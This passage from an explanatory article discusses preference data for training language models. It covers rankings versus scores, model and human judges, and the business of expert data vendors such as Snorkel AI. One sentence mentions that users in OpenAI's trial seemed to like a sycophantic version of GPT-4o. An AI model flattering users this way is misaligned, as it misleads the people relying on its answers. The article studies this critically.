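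Zhao and colleagues' evidence that the problem occurs in practice comes from 50 questions in two collections of mathematics and reasoning problems. They selected two correct answers to each question, one in which the model backtracked to reconsider a step and one in which it didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. This is a reasonable choice for any one pair, since backtracking makes a correct answer longer. Most of the backtracking they examined in DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason, also served no purpose. But backtracking presumably helps when a step is wrong. The experiment would be more convincing with human annotators.

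*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by proving that no method using only comparisons can always select the model people would like best, because comparisons don't record how much a gain on one prompt is worth relative to a loss on another. The researchers also followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. Results on some got steadily worse as training went on, so DPO was making unrequested trade-offs between prompts.

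Both papers recommend collecting some scores as well as rankings. A score can show that an answer is terrible, or how much better one answer is than another. According to a result that Zhao and colleagues take from voting theory, the number of scores need grow only with the square of log m to keep the loss within a constant factor, however many strategies there are. They conclude that tasks such as research reports and travel plans need "grounded human scoring".

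The theorem is about the form of the feedback and would apply equally to rankings by a language model, so it doesn't show that feedback must come from people. A language model can give scores too. The argument for using people is that a score is useful only if it tracks what an answer is worth to somebody. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to calibrate such scores, which won't be easy because a 4 out of 5 for a travel plan may not mean the same as a 4 for a poem.

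Many developers collect some of the missing information and then discard it. Lambert notes that labellers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer (on an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work), but that developers reduce this to a plain choice before training the reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a process that keeps more of it. Annotators score each answer separately for factual grounding, safety and format before comparing answers side by side. They also see the reference notes that the system retrieved, so they can check facts instead of relying on intuition.

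### Who checks the result?

If a language model labels the training pairs and a similar model grades the outcome, a mistake that both models make can go undetected. Some recent projects therefore save their human labels for checking.

*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) is about replies to pupils who have made a mistake in mathematics. People compared 337 pairs of replies, and the researchers inferred 77 more comparisons from these (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). All 414 pairs went into the test set. One of the training sets was synthetic and had 11,346 pairs. The researchers generated improved versions of weak replies and deliberately damaged versions of good ones, so they knew which should win without asking anyone. This is close to programmatic labelling, which also keeps hand labels for the test set.

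In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), the pairs are records of the steps that an AI agent took. A panel of language models scores each record from 1 to 5, and a separate judge then compares the two directly. The researchers keep only pairs on which the panel and the judge agree. Two people then choose the better record in a sample of the pairs, and their kappa ranges from 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the type of task. This kappa measures how well the two people agreed with each other, so it shows that the pairs had a fairly clear answer. The researchers take it as confirmation that the labels are reliable, but testing that would require measuring how well the people agreed with the panel.

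Xu and colleagues' study had no human check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided which answers won, and the researchers chose it partly because GPT models had supplied the labels and might favour their own style. Using Claude was a sensible precaution against one kind of shared error, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting models.

The case against relying on human checks is that people aren't very good at them. Crowd workers missed factual errors in HH-RLHF, and users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Checking also gets harder as answers get longer. Alex Ratner, who led the original Snorkel research and now runs Snorkel AI, says on the podcast Chain of Thought that anybody can compare a number with an answer key, but a 30-page legal report with 50 citations is difficult even for people to verify.

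Programs check some work, such as formal proofs, better than people do, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. For open-ended tasks, people seem most useful when they decide in advance what a good answer must contain and then audit samples of the results.

### What laboratories pay for

Lambert writes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how much of the preference data for their latest models comes from people, and that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. The largest recent human datasets released for open models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections.

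According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, usually through specialised vendors. Laboratories have to book weeks ahead to get people who can judge mathematics or code. The labels arrive in weekly batches, and buyers often discard much of the early batches because the quality is poor. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a finished model. Chatbot users also rank answers without pay when asked which of two replies is better, though some companies may use those choices only to evaluate models.

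Frontier laboratories still each spend about $1 billion a year on human training data, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026), a Chinese-language news report. The estimate covers all kinds of human data, so it doesn't show how much is spent on ranking answers.

Snorkel AI, founded in 2019, began by selling an alternative to hand labelling. Its first product, Snorkel Flow, was software for programmatic labelling. The company still specialised in data labelling when Fortune (2021) reported that investors valued it at $1 billion. In 2025 it switched from selling software that helps developers make training data to selling finished datasets (Deutscher, 2026). Snorkel AI (2026) announced a $350 million funding round on 22 September, at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026). Ratner put annual revenue at $375 million,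 based on the current rate of sales. 張 gives about $20 million for a year earlier.

Snorkel AI relies on tens of thousands of experts in fields such as programming, law and medicine. They write tasks for reinforcement learning, and human reviewers grade the models' work against rubrics that can run to several pages. When two reviewers give the same answer different scores, the company takes the rubric to be inconsistent and revises it. A label model would instead have lowered its estimate of one reviewer's accuracy.

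The business still uses automation. 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026) reports that experts design the scenarios and scoring criteria while thousands of specialised AI models do much of the quality control. But according to the notes to Ratner's April 2026 podcast interview, review and labelling make up 40% to 50% of Snorkel AI's data work, even with the best models helping. Ratner says that most of the datasets and training environments are valuable only if they expose something current models can't do, and that sometimes this is all the company gets paid for. Demand for human work will probably persist in that part of the market, because a model that fails at a task is bad at judging whether others have done it well.

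According to 張, Ratner told Reuters that people will be involved in all the data that laboratories use for the foreseeable future, and that it will all also need synthetic data and automation to keep up with the growing complexity. Ratner sells both, so the forecast is not neutral.

Snorkel AI's growth is good evidence that laboratories will pay a lot for tasks, rubrics and reviews from experts, but much weaker evidence about labelling functions. The company may have changed course because language models now do simple classification cheaply, because finished data sells better than software, or because labelling functions don't suit the tasks that laboratories want. The revenue figures don't show which of these explanations is right. They also overstate the change, because the price of a dataset includes the experts' pay, while customers who bought the software had to supply their own experts.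 None of the figures separates labels given by people from those produced by programs or models.
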